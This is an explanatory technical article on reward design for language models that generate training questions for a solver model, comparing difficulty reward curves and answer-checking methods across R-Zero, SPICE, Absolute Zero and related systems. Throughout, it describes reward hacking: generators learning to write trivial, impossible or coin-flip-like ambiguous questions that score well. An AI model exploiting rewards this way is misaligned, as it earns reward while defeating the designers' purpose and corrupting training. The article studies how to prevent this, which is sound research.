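# Designing rewards for a question-generating model so that trivial and nonsensical questions do not pay

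## How a question generator is trained against a solver

Language models improve at mathematics and programming partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely in future. This requires many problems, and people have supplied most of them, along with the answers. A question generator is a language model that writes the problems instead. The generator is also trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward depends on how a second model, the solver, performs on its questions. If the reward is poorly designed, questions that are worthless as practice earn high rewards, and the generator learns to write them.

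*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to build a question generator. The obvious one is the cost of human annotation, and the other is that relying on human-written tasks may limit systems meant to exceed human ability. Researchers had by then found ways to train without answer keys, for instance by rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Those methods still need questions, and *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the bottleneck then moves from labelling answers to finding good questions. A fixed collection of questions also becomes too easy as the solver improves, whereas a generator that trains alongside the solver can in principle keep producing questions that challenge it.

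### Policy, reward and advantage

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every action available in a situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, which are words and word fragments. The generator is a policy for writing questions, and the solver is a policy for answering them. A reward is a number that the designer's formula assigns to a finished output.

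R-Zero trains both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The model produces a group of n outputs from the same prompt, each output receives a reward r, and output i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation (R-Zero adds a tiny constant to it, to avoid dividing by zero). The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A cap limits how far one step can move the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from the earlier version.

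Because of the subtraction, a group in which every output earns the same reward provides no training signal. For example, suppose a model answers one question ten times, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If all ten answers are right, or all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero. If five are right, the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If only one is right, it gets +3 because the standard deviation is small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this side effect for questions that a model nearly always or nearly never gets right.

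The generator's group consists of questions, and dividing by the group's standard deviation is a greater concern here than it is for the solver. Suppose three questions earn 0.2 and a fourth earns 0.8. The fourth gets an advantage of about 1.7, and it would get the same advantage if it had earned only 0.3. Because the advantage depends on a question's standing within its group, a loophole that earns only slightly more reward than sound questions can still be strongly reinforced.

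### One round of R-Zero

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, starts with two copies of one base model. One becomes the generator (called the Challenger in the paper) and the other becomes the solver.

The generator trains first, while the solver's weights stay frozen. The generator writes a group of mathematics questions, and any question without the required opening and closing tags gets a reward of 0. For each of the others, the solver samples ten answers, and a program finds the most common answer and computes its share of the ten, called the majority share. This share determines the difficulty reward, the part of the generator's reward that depends on the solver's answers. In R-Zero this is the tent reward, 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, where p is the majority share, and it peaks when half of the answers agree. The generator's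 total reward is the difficulty reward minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch, with a minimum of zero. GRPO then uses the total rewards to update the generator.

The generator is then frozen and writes 8,000 new questions to train the solver. The solver answers each question ten times, and a consistency filter keeps only those for which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one. Each remaining question enters the training set with its most common answer as a pseudo-label, which stands in for the correct answer even though nobody has checked it.

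The solver trains on this set, again with GRPO. Its reward is 1 for an answer identical to the pseudo-label and 0 for any other answer. The next round begins by training the generator against the updated solver. None of the training uses human-written questions or answers.

### Solve rate and majority share

Huang and colleagues call the majority share the solver's "empirical accuracy". The name is misleading because the calculation doesn't use a correct answer. It would better fit the solve rate, which is the share of the solver's sampled attempts that an independent check marks correct.

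Suppose the generator produces the question "How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both?" There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5. The 6 multiples of 15 appear in both lists, so subtracting them twice gives the correct answer, 40. Subtracting them only once is an easy mistake and gives 46. If six of the solver's ten answers are 46, three are 40 and one is 52, the majority share is 0.6 but the solve rate is 0.3. R-Zero gives the generator a reward of 0.8 for this question, before any repetition penalty. The filter keeps the question, and 46 becomes its pseudo-label. If the solver's answers split the same way during training, each 46 gets an advantage of about +0.8 and each 40 gets about −1.2, which trains the solver away from the correct answer.

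As long as both counts treat equivalent forms of an answer alike, the solve rate cannot exceed the majority share, because the correct answer is at most as common as the most common one. But the solve rate can be lower. If the majority share is one half, the solver might be right half the time or never. The majority share can also be computed for any question, even one that has no answer.

Other loops avoid the substitution because something outside the solver determines which answers are correct. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both writes and solves programming tasks, and running the code provides the check. SPICE, which *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists as a related method, draws its questions and reference answers from documents. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a loop for questions about video, computes both the validity check and the answer's reward from an execution trace instead of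 a majority vote. R-Zero does not need an outside check, so it can work on free-text mathematics questions, but it has to rely on the majority share.

### Two simple rewards that fail

Suppose the designer rewards the generator whenever the solver answers correctly. The best question for the generator is then one the solver never gets wrong, such as 2 + 2. In any group the easiest question gets the highest reward, so GRPO moves the generator towards easier questions until all ten of the solver's answers are correct. The generator then receives full reward, but the solver's advantages are all zero, so it learns nothing.

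If the reward is reversed, so that the generator earns it when the solver fails, hard questions are rewarded, but impossible questions are rewarded at least as much and are much easier to write. A missing condition or a contradiction in the premises is enough to make every attempt fail. If the generator also supplies the answer key, it can get the same effect by attaching a wrong answer to an easy question. The solver's rewards are again all the same, this time all zero. Replacing correctness with agreement does not help, because the reversed reward then favors scattered answers, which vague questions tend to produce. Both the original and the reversed reward invite reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

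Years earlier, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues worked on this problem with agents that move about in simulated environments. Their 2017 paper, *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, splits one agent into two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob must then undo what Alice did or, after the environment is reset, repeat it. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's time minus hers, with a floor at zero. Among tasks that Bob fails, Alice therefore gets the most reward for those she completed quickly, which favours the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do.

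Impossible tasks rarely arise in this set-up because Alice proposes a task by carrying it out, in an environment that can be reset or is nearly reversible. A language model, however, can write a question without showing that it has an answer, which causes much of the difficulty with language models. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also noticed that Alice's reward favours the single hardest task for Bob over a range of hard tasks. In a simulated swimming environment, Alice ended up mostly teaching Bob to move in one direction.

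Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) argued directly for goals of intermediate difficulty in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which appeared at a conference in 2018. Their generator proposes positions for a simulated robot to reach, and its training favours positions that the robot currently reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. Harder positions almost never give the robot a reward to learn from, and easier ones repeat what it has already mastered. Any lower limit under 25% and any upper limit over 75% gave basically the same result. R-Zero's filter also keeps a middle band, but it measures only agreement. The robot's success rate is a true solve rate because the simulator records whether the robot arrived.

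### What R-Zero gained, and four kinds of bad question

The main result is for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about four billion parameters, whose average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose 6.49 points in three rounds, from 42.58 to 49.07. The 7.54-point gain in general-domain reasoning given in the abstract is the change in an average of four scores, one of which is the mathematics score. The average over the three general benchmarks alone rose by about 7.9 points, even though the training questions were mathematical. The eight-billion-parameter version gained 5.51 points in mathematics, and two models descended from Meta's Llama gained 2.68 and 2.11.

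Huang and colleagues also trained a solver on questions from an untrained generator, which shows how much training the generator adds. On Qwen3-4B-Base, that solver scored 44.36, substantially below the 48.06 reached after one full round of R-Zero. On the smaller Llama descendant, the two scores were nearly the same, at 27.51 and 27.76.

The size of the headline gain is also uncertain. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and reached almost the same peak average, 49.10, but measured the untrained model at 46.17, which shrinks the gain to 2.9 points. More than half of the discrepancy comes from the Minerva benchmark, where the untrained model scored 38.24 in the original paper and 51.84 in the rerun. Differences in how the two groups extracted and judged answers may be responsible. An untuned model can lose marks because of how it lays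 out its answers, and a result from Chen and colleagues suggests that this effect can be large. On linear equations, their loop raised a model's accuracy from 0.440 to 0.600, while a baseline trained with a format reward reached 0.553. By round ten of the R-Zero rerun, the average had dropped to 34.60, far below the untrained model's score.

Four kinds of question can waste a training run or damage the solver. A trivial question is one the solver already answers correctly nearly every time, so it learns nothing more from it. An ill-posed question has no definite answer, perhaps because a condition is missing, and the solver's answers vary just as they would on a difficult question. A repeated question sets the same task in other words or with other numbers, and can be detected only by comparing it with the rest of the batch. A useless question may have none of these faults, but practice on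 it, such as working through a long chain of pointless arithmetic, improves nothing that anyone needs the solver to do.

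## Choosing the difficulty at which the reward peaks

Rewarding the generator for the solver's right answers produces trivial questions, and rewarding it for wrong answers produces impossible ones, so the difficulty reward has to be low at solve rates of 0 and 1 and higher somewhere in between. Designers have tried at least six such curves. Most peak where the solver succeeds half the time, though the case for that peak is weaker than it first looks. One influential rule instead gives more reward the more often the solver fails, as long as it succeeds at least once.

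### The formulas

The tent reward that Huang and colleagues use is 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, where p is the solve rate. It equals 2p below one half and 2(1 − p) above it, so a reward of min(p, 1 − p) is exactly half as large. If the reward has no other terms, this factor of two makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It matters when there are other terms. For example, if the designer also subtracts a penalty for repetition, halving the difficulty reward doubles the relative weight of that penalty.

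Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, base their reward on the variance of the solver's marks. Their questions come with reference answers from documents, so a program can mark every attempt 1 or 0, and the variance of those marks is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at one half and smaller everywhere else. The reward is

exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

where exp(x) means e to the power x. It reaches 1 at one half but never quite falls to zero. At p = 0 and p = 1 it is still about 0.04, and since a malformed question earns −0.1, an impossible question in the right format comes out slightly ahead of a malformed one.

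*Absolute Zero*, as Liu and colleagues describe it, gives a question a reward of 1 − p when the solver's success rate p is strictly between 0 and 1, and zero at either end. The reward rises as questions get harder, then drops to zero when every attempt fails. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts this rule for a model that plants bugs in real code repositories and then tries to repair them. The reward is 1 − 1.8p between the ends, −0.8 at the ends, and −1 for a bug that fails the validity checks. Since 1 − 1.8p equals 1.8(1 − p) − 0.8, the reward for a valid bug is the *Absolute Zero* reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8. Lowering it matters only in relation to the −1 for invalid bugs. A valid bug that the solver never fixes scores 0.2 above an invalid one, while a hard but fixable bug can score well above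 zero.

Chen and colleagues use a pass/fail rule that gives a reward of 1 unless the question is too easy or too hard. In arithmetic and algebra they have no answer key, so they count a question as too easy when all four of the solver's answers agree and too hard when all four differ. In programming, the generator gets the reward when the solver's program passes some but not all of the five tests the generator wrote. This measures difficulty by the share of tests one attempt passes, not by the solve rate over several attempts.

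Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D²Evo*, give the full reward when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. The reward drops quickly outside that range, as (p/0.4)² below it and ((1 − p)/0.4)² above it. Wei and colleagues analyse the family p^a(1 − p)^b alongside their own rule. Its peak is at p = a/(a + b), so the designer can move it by changing the exponents. Equal exponents put the peak at 0.5, and a = 1 with b = 4 puts it at 0.2.

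The table gives each rule's reward at six solve rates. The last family's two rules are scaled so that their highest value is 1.

| Difficulty reward | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent reward | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| min(p, 1 − p) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance reward | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
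| 1 − p, zero at the ends | 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pass/fail rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat band, 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| p(1 − p), scaled | 0 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| p(1 − p)^4, scaled | 0 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0 |

The rules differ most on hard questions. A question the solver answers correctly one time in ten earns almost nothing under the flat band and close to the maximum under the *Absolute Zero* rule.

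The p = 0 column does not apply when p is a majority share, as it is in both R-Zero and D²Evo. The most common of ten answers accounts for at least one of them, so p cannot fall below 0.1. A question that draws ten different answers therefore still earns 0.2 under the tent reward.

### The argument for one half

The simplest argument for a peak at one half comes from the solver's training. When a share p of its attempts at a question are right, GRPO gives the right ones an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and the wrong ones −√(p/(1 − p)). The average size of an advantage is then 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at one half, 0.87 at one quarter, 0.6 at one tenth and 0 when p is 0 or 1. A question at one half therefore gives the strongest signal, but one at one quarter is nearly as good, because the signal declines much more gently than the tent reward.

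Huang and colleagues give a more formal argument in an appendix. It concerns the distance between the current solver and an optimal policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they come apart. The optimal policy here is not a perfect solver. It is the policy that best balances earning reward against staying close to the current solver, and a number β sets the weight on staying close. The claim is that

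KL divergence ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The right-hand side of the bound is largest at p = 1/2. If the distance measures how much the solver has left to learn from a question, the generator should aim for questions with p = 1/2. Zhang and colleagues repeat the bound, and both papers credit it to earlier work on choosing training problems by difficulty.

The bound cannot hold in general, at least for the usual form of this optimal policy. That policy multiplies the probability of every right answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales, so the divergence is exactly ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. This is close to the supposed lower bound, p(1 − p)/(2β²), when β is large. But when β = 0.1 and p = 1/2, the divergence is about 4.3, while the bound is 12.5.

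Changing β also moves the peak. At β = 0.1, the divergence is largest near p = 0.1. R-Zero gives its drift penalty a weight of 0.01, and if that weight is used as β, the peak is near p = 0.01. Following the formula exactly would then mean choosing questions that the solver almost never gets right.

That would be bad advice, because at p = 0.01 all ten of the solver's attempts would fail about nine times in ten, leaving GRPO with no learning signal. Distance from an optimal policy measures how far the solver could eventually move, not how far the next update will move it. A lower bound on that distance is even less informative, because a question with a smaller bound may have the larger true distance. Progress on one question also need not carry over to any other.

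The most important assumption is that p measures true correctness. The "optimal" policy in the argument is optimal for whatever reward the solver trains on. If that reward is based on a wrong pseudo-label, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer more often, and a large distance means training can do more damage. The algebra is the same whether the pseudo-label is right or wrong, so the argument does not rule this out.

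There is also a reasonable case for aiming at a success rate somewhat below one half, because the solver improves as it trains and a question it answers half the time soon becomes easy. Zhang and colleagues tracked 3,180 problems with known answers as their eight-billion-parameter solver improved. At the start, 1,087 were easy, 1,039 medium and 1,054 hard. After three rounds, 2,276 were easy, 408 medium and 496 hard. When a generator trains against a frozen solver, the bound does not account for how the solver will change afterwards.

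Experiments support targeting the middle of the difficulty range in general. D²Evo gives its generator real problems, called anchors, as examples for writing new ones, and normally picks anchors of medium difficulty for the current solver. When Zhang and colleagues picked anchors at random instead, the average mathematics score fell from 51.35 to 49.22 for the four-billion-parameter model and from 55.32 to 53.11 for the eight-billion-parameter model. This tests the choice of examples more than the shape of the reward, but it is consistent with the robot experiments of Florensa and colleagues, where the exact limits of the middle band made little difference.

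### What a handful of attempts does to the peak

The generator's reward never depends on p itself. The solver makes G attempts, k of them succeed, and the formula uses k/G. Wei and colleagues point out that the generator therefore learns to maximise an average over the possible values of k:

R(p) = Σ C(G, k) p^k (1 − p)^(G − k) r(k/G)

Here r is the reward formula, the sum runs from k = 0 to k = G, and C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed.

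For the *Absolute Zero* rule the sum has a short form. If the rule paid 1 − k/G for every k, the average would be 1 − p. The case k = G would pay nothing anyway. The case k = 0 would pay 1, and it happens with probability (1 − p)^G, but the rule withholds that payment. So

R(p) = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^G

Setting the derivative to zero gives G(1 − p)^(G − 1) = 1, so the reward peaks at p = 1 − (1/G)^(1/(G − 1)). The peak is at 0.37 for four attempts, 0.26 for eight, 0.17 for sixteen and 0.06 for sixty-four. The rule of Wei and colleagues has the same peak, because stretching and shifting a curve vertically doesn't change where it peaks. They put the optimum for eight attempts at around 0.2, a little below the exact value.

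Under this rule, the number of attempts, G, sets the target difficulty as well as the amount of computing. If a designer raises G from 8 to 64 to get less noisy measurements, the reward now peaks for questions that the solver gets right about one time in sixteen. If the solver still trains with eight attempts per question, about 59% of its groups on such questions will contain no success at all, and it will learn nothing from those groups.

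Rewards that are symmetric about one half don't have this problem. For the plain variance p(1 − p), the average is (1 − 1/G) · p(1 − p), so sampling shrinks the whole curve by the same factor and leaves the peak where it was. The exponential version in SPICE, the tent reward, the flat band and the pass/fail rule also keep their peaks at one half for every G above 1, because each has a single symmetric hump that averaging over k cannot shift to one side. A designer who uses one of these rewards can change the number of attempts without changing the target difficulty.

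Sampling does flatten these reward curves, though. With ten attempts, a question with a true solve rate of one half splits five to five only about a quarter of the time, so its average tent reward is 0.75 instead of 1. A question at one quarter averages 0.49. The pass/fail reward changes the most. It drops abruptly to zero when all attempts pass or all fail, but its average falls gradually as the true solve rate p approaches 0 or 1. With eight attempts, that average is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8, which is 0.99 at one half, 0.90 at one quarter and 0.57 at one tenth.

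Rules that look very different in a plot can therefore give the generator fairly similar incentives, and Wei and colleagues suspect that this explains one of their results. They replaced their reward with a simpler one that ignores the solve rate and gives 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, then compared the resulting models on 1,231 software tasks. Including the solve rate gave only a slight advantage, which they call largely negligible. They put the evaluation noise at around 2% on one of the two benchmarks, so a small real benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Their explanation is that the generator can learn very little about what made a bug hard from a single noisy number.

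I would be wrong to read this as proof that difficulty rewards are useless everywhere, and the set-up explains why.

The validity checks require a minimum number of changed files and failing tests, which filters out many trivial bugs before difficulty affects the reward. Repairs are also checked by running program tests, so a bug that is too hard wastes compute but doesn't teach the solver anything false. In a loop with pseudo-labels, a question that is too hard is likely to add a wrong answer to the training data.

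### Whether the generator reaches its target

R-Zero provides some evidence that the tent reward steers the generator. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, after filtering, and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The solver that each generator had trained against scored 48% on that generator's questions in round one, when the solver was still untrained, 53% in round two and 45% in round three. The questions also became harder for a fixed solver, since the one from the end of round one scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third.

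A set of questions can average near one half even if half of them are trivial and the other half impossible. The filter keeps the most extreme version of this out of R-Zero's training data, but it acts only after the generator has written the questions. When Zhang and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves and measured its questions against the solver of the same round, the questions were spread fairly evenly over the difficulty levels, while D²Evo's clustered in the middle. The flat band may have helped, but D²Evo's generator also works from anchors of medium difficulty, so the clustering can't be attributed to the reward alone.

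The variance reward also makes questions harder as training goes on. Liu and colleagues froze the solver at step 200 and gave it questions from successively later versions of the generator. Its pass rate fell from 55% to 35% by step 640. When they instead froze the generator at step 200, the pass rate of later solvers rose from 55% to 85%. Most of the questions would therefore have become too easy if the generator had not kept changing.

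### SPICE's comparison of four rewards

Liu and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison of reward curves. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with four generator rewards and report using the same configuration each time, with 20,000 documents, 640 training steps and eight attempts per question. The untrained model averages 35.8 over eleven benchmarks, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning. Training with the *Absolute Zero* reward raised the average to 40.7. A threshold reward, which is 1 unless all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, raised it to 41.4. R-Zero's tent reward raised it to 43.6 and the variance reward to 44.9.

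Rewards that peak at one half score clearly higher than the other two, but the lowest score may have little to do with the reward. On all eleven benchmarks, the entry for the *Absolute Zero* reward is identical to the paper's entry for the complete *Absolute Zero* system, which trains on programming tasks and uses no documents. Two separate training runs are very unlikely to match to the decimal on every benchmark, so the paper most likely reports the same results twice. If so, the 4.2-point gap reflects a different method, not only a different reward.

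The 1.3-point difference between the tent and the variance reward is also hard to interpret because the two rewards may define p differently. The variance reward uses the documents' answers to compute p, whereas R-Zero's reward, as Liu and colleagues describe it, uses the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. If the experiment followed that description, it changed both the shape of the curve and the meaning of p. Liu and colleagues also say that their reward captures the full spread of the solver's answers, but the variance of a set of right-or-wrong marks is p(1 − p), which depends only on p.

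The shape of the reward alone seems unlikely to account for much. With eight attempts per question, a question with a true solve rate of one half earns 0.91 on average under the variance reward, and one with a true solve rate of one quarter earns 0.68. Under the tent reward, the averages are 0.73 and 0.48. The better question's advantage is therefore almost the same under the variance reward (0.23) and the tent reward (0.24).

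Liu and colleagues also argue that their smooth curve gives better gradients near the peak and avoids destabilising jumps. But GRPO-style training uses only the reward's value, not its derivative, and with eight attempts p can take only nine values.

The differences between rewards could be partly due to chance, because the paper gives one score per reward and no spread over repeated training runs. Chen and colleagues ran each setting three times, and the standard deviations for their self-play models ranged from 0.5 to 5.1 percentage points on a single benchmark. An average over eleven benchmarks varies less, but a lucky run can raise many scores together, so averaging removes less noise than it would if the benchmarks were independent. If the standard deviation of the average were one point, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A gap of 1.3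 points would then be unremarkable, while the 3.5 points between the threshold and the variance reward would be fairly good evidence of a real difference.

Results from other groups suggest similar caution. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WIST*, use a variance reward of the same form and reran both SPICE and R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base. SPICE, trained only on mathematical documents, scored 41.8 and R-Zero scored 40.6, compared with 43.2 and 39.5 in the SPICE paper. SPICE's lead was therefore 1.2 points instead of 3.7, and SPICE differs from R-Zero in much more than its reward curve.

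A symmetric reward that peaks at one half is therefore a sensible default. The comparison doesn't settle which symmetric reward to use, and I see no good reason to spend much effort choosing.

### What the curve removes

The dependable effect of all these rewards is to discourage questions at both extremes of difficulty. A question that the solver always or never gets right gets a reward of zero, or 0.04 under SPICE's version. That is enough to avoid the failures of the two simple rewards, one of which leads to questions like 2 + 2 and the other to questions with contradictory premises.

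The rules differ a little for very easy and very hard questions. With eight attempts, a question that the solver gets right 98% of the time earns 0.15 on average under the pass/fail rule, because a single wrong answer triggers the full reward. It earns 0.04 under the tent reward. A question that the solver gets right 2% of the time earns 0.13 on average under the *Absolute Zero* rule and 0.04 under the tent reward.

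All of this holds for a true solve rate. With a majority share, questions that the solver never gets right can still pay.

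## Choosing what the solver's answers are checked against

R-Zero's difficulty reward depends only on the share of the solver's answers that match the majority answer, so a question with no definite answer can get as high a reward as a hard one. No change to the reward curve will fix this, because the designer needs information that the solver's own answers do not contain. The main sources are documents, code execution, search results and other models.

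### Why a coin flip looks like a hard problem

Suppose the generator writes "Flip a fair coin. Does it land heads or tails?" and the solver answers heads half the time. Ten samples split five to five 25% of the time, six to four 41% of the time and seven to three 23% of the time. These splits receive tent rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the expected reward over all splits is 0.754. All three pass R-Zero's consistency filter, which keeps questions with three to seven matching answers, so the question enters the training set about 89% of the time.

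A sound problem that the solver gets right half the time has the same expected reward as the coin question, 0.754, and also passes the filter about 89% of the time, whether the solver's wrong answers are all the same or all different. If they are all the same, the samples split exactly as they do for the coin. If they are all different, the right answer is nearly always the most common one, and its count varies just as the count of heads did.

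Some undefined questions do even better. If each answer is equally likely, "Pick a whole number from 1 to 3" earns an average reward of 0.865 and passes the filter 99% of the time. A question so vague that it draws ten different answers fails the filter, but its reward of 0.2 is still higher than the 0 for a trivial question. R-Zero's generator trains on groups of four questions, so GRPO strongly reinforces the vague question if the other three are trivial.

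A language model asked to flip a coin may well favour heads, but an ambiguous question can split its answers as evenly as a fair coin would. One example is "A gardener plants a tree every 5 metres along a 100-metre path. How many trees are there?" The answer is 21 if there is a tree at both ends and 20 if only one end has one, so a solver that switches between these readings will give both answers.

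Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it, and aleatoric if it belongs to the question itself. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that measures of a model's uncertainty do not separate the two, even in combination. In one case, an error predictor based on how much a model's answers vary in meaning gave an ambiguous question a 73.8% chance of a wrong answer. A separate classifier for ambiguity added useful information. These results fit the fact that any score computed from answers alone must be the same for a sound problem and a coin flip if both produce the same mix of answers.

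Huang and colleagues argue that their filter also works as quality control, because a very low majority share often means that a question is ambiguous or ill-posed. The filter does remove vague questions with scattered answers, but it keeps coin-flip questions, whose majority share falls in the middle of the accepted band. Training without the filter lowered the mathematics average from 49.07 to 47.35 and the general average from 31.15 to 26.69. Because the filter also removes trivial questions, this experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from better labels.

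### How often R-Zero's pseudo-labels are right

Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels against a stronger model's answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, 79% of the labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Another set of measurements, with Gemini as the judge, gave 71.0%, 56.2%, 48.8% and, in a fourth round, 42.2%. Accuracy fell from each round to the next in both series, but they should not be merged because they are 14 points apart by the third round.

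Some of the fall is expected, because a majority vote becomes less reliable as questions get harder. But these figures don't show how many questions had an answer at all. A judge model usually gives some answer even to an undefined question, and if the label is a coin flip between two answers, it will match the judge's half the time. An accuracy of 63% could mean that every question was sound and 37% of the labels were wrong, or that 74% of the questions were undefined with coin-flip labels and all the other labels were right. A better answer key could correct the wrong labels in the first case but wouldn't help with the undefined questions in the second, because they have no right label.

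The solver improved at first despite inaccurate labels. The four-billion-parameter model reached its best mathematics average, 49.12, in the third round, when Gemini agreed with fewer than half of the labels. Its average fell to 46.52 in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked in the first round, when its labels were 70.6% accurate, then declined. Huang and colleagues conclude that label noise is not the only cause of the collapse. They suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce the model's diversity or amplify its biases.

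They also tried using a single model as both generator and solver. Its label accuracy, again judged by Gemini, fell from 63.4% at the start to 32.6% by the third round, and its average mathematics score fell after the first round. They attribute this to overconfidence caused by a bias that the two roles share. SPICE, *Absolute Zero* and Search Self-play also use one model for both roles, but their answer keys do not come from the solver's vote.

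### Answers from a document the solver cannot see

In SPICE, the generator reads a passage of up to 5,992 tokens and writes a question along with an answer extracted from the passage. The solver sees only the question, and its answer is checked against the extracted one. Liu and colleagues argue that hiding the passage keeps the questions challenging because the generator has information that the solver lacks.

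A fixed answer key removes most of the reward for vague questions. If the solver's answers scatter, few or none match the key, and a question with no matches earns only 0.04. But if a question asks for the result of a coin flip and the key is heads, the solver is right half the time. That question earns 0.91 on average, as much as a sound problem with the same success rate, and the solver then trains on its lucky guesses.

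Multiple-choice questions make lucky guesses more likely. SPICE's questions have four options, so a solver that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, which gives the generator an average reward of 0.68. Any question that makes sense only alongside the passage, such as which of four people the author mentions first, could get that reward. If the solver can rule out two options, the average rises to 0.91.

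SPICE counts a question as valid if it has the right format and a program can parse it. It doesn't check that the question leads to the answer in the key. The generator's prompt includes instructions to make questions solvable without the document and to test them, but no term in the reward enforces these instructions.

Liu and colleagues give an example of the generator working well. Given a passage about the scale of the solar system, an early version asked for the diameter of the Moon. A later version described an alien moon of the same diameter, gave its orbital distance, and asked how far away a star the size of the Sun must be for perfect eclipses. The solver needs to know the Sun's diameter, but everything else is in the question.

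The average score was 43.9 when training used documents and 40.7 when it did not. This is a good reason to use documents, but weaker evidence for using a fixed answer key, because removing the documents removes the subject matter as well as the answers.

It is unclear whether mixing multiple-choice and free-form questions works better than using free-form questions alone. Liu and colleagues report overall averages of 42.0 for multiple-choice questions alone, 43.7 for free-form questions alone and 44.9 for a mixture. But the free-form run averaged 52.5 on the seven mathematics benchmarks and 31.8 on the four general ones, which combine to 45.0, not 43.7. If the separate averages are right, the mixture had no overall advantage over free-form questions, whose answers are much harder to guess than multiple-choice answers.

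*CasePlay* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for medicine. The generator writes multiple-choice questions from a case report, and the solver answers without seeing the report. The tent reward is based on how often the solver's answer matches the generator's target answer. This arrangement has the same weakness with guesses, but CasePlay also scores question quality, since questions of similar difficulty can require very different reasoning.

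### Answers from running a program

Code gives a stronger guarantee because running the program determines the output for a given input. *Absolute Zero* builds each task from a program, an input and an output. For a deduction task, the generator writes the program and the input, Python computes the output, and the solver has to predict it. The generator doesn't supply the answer, so it cannot attach a wrong one. In an abduction task, the solver has to find an input that produces a given output, and in an induction task it has to infer the program.

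A proposal that does not yield a valid combination of program, input and output receives a reward of −1, the same as a formatting error, while a valid task never receives less than 0. This encourages the generator to write valid tasks even before it learns to make them the right difficulty.

Coin-flip questions can still get through if the program uses random numbers, because the output of a single run would become the answer key. Execution therefore needs a determinism check, which runs the program several times and rejects it if the outputs differ. If a program prints the result of a fair coin flip, two runs agree half the time and five runs agree one time in sixteen. Blocking random-number functions and access to the system clock also helps, since repeated runs can miss a program whose output rarely changes.

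Abduction also needs care because different inputs can produce the same output. If a program squares its input and the output is 9, both 3 and −3 are correct. Comparing the solver's answer with the generator's original input would mark one of them wrong, so the score on a sound question would depend on which correct answer the solver happened to give. Running the program on the solver's answer and checking that it outputs 9 avoids this.

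Even when a program is deterministic, a particular solver may only be able to guess its output. For example, a program could scramble a long number thousands of times and print whether the result is odd or even. There is exactly one right answer, but a solver that cannot carry out the steps will still be right about half the time. Because the label is correct, training on it teaches the solver nothing false, but the solver learns little from a lucky guess.

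A question with a reliable answer can still be badly worded. *Tempo-Zero* computes its answers from an execution trace, but its generator phrases the questions and options freely, so they can be ambiguous or give away the answer. The system therefore screens the generator's questions. The solver also answers a standard question for each set of events, whether or not any of the generator's versions passes.

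### Checking a question against the search behind it

Running a program cannot settle most questions of fact. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) train a model to write and answer questions that take several searches of Wikipedia. The generator starts with an answer taken from public training datasets, searches for facts that lead to it, and writes a question that should take the solver a set number of searches. The answer is known from the start, but the question still has to be shown to lead to it.

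This matters more than in the other loops, because the generator's reward is 1 minus the solve rate, so an impossible question would get the maximum reward. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues first have the solver answer from the documents the generator found, without searching. If the answer matches the answer key, the question passes, and the solver then attempts it several times with search but without those documents. They exclude questions that fail from the update, along with questions that are very short, contain the answer or involved no search.

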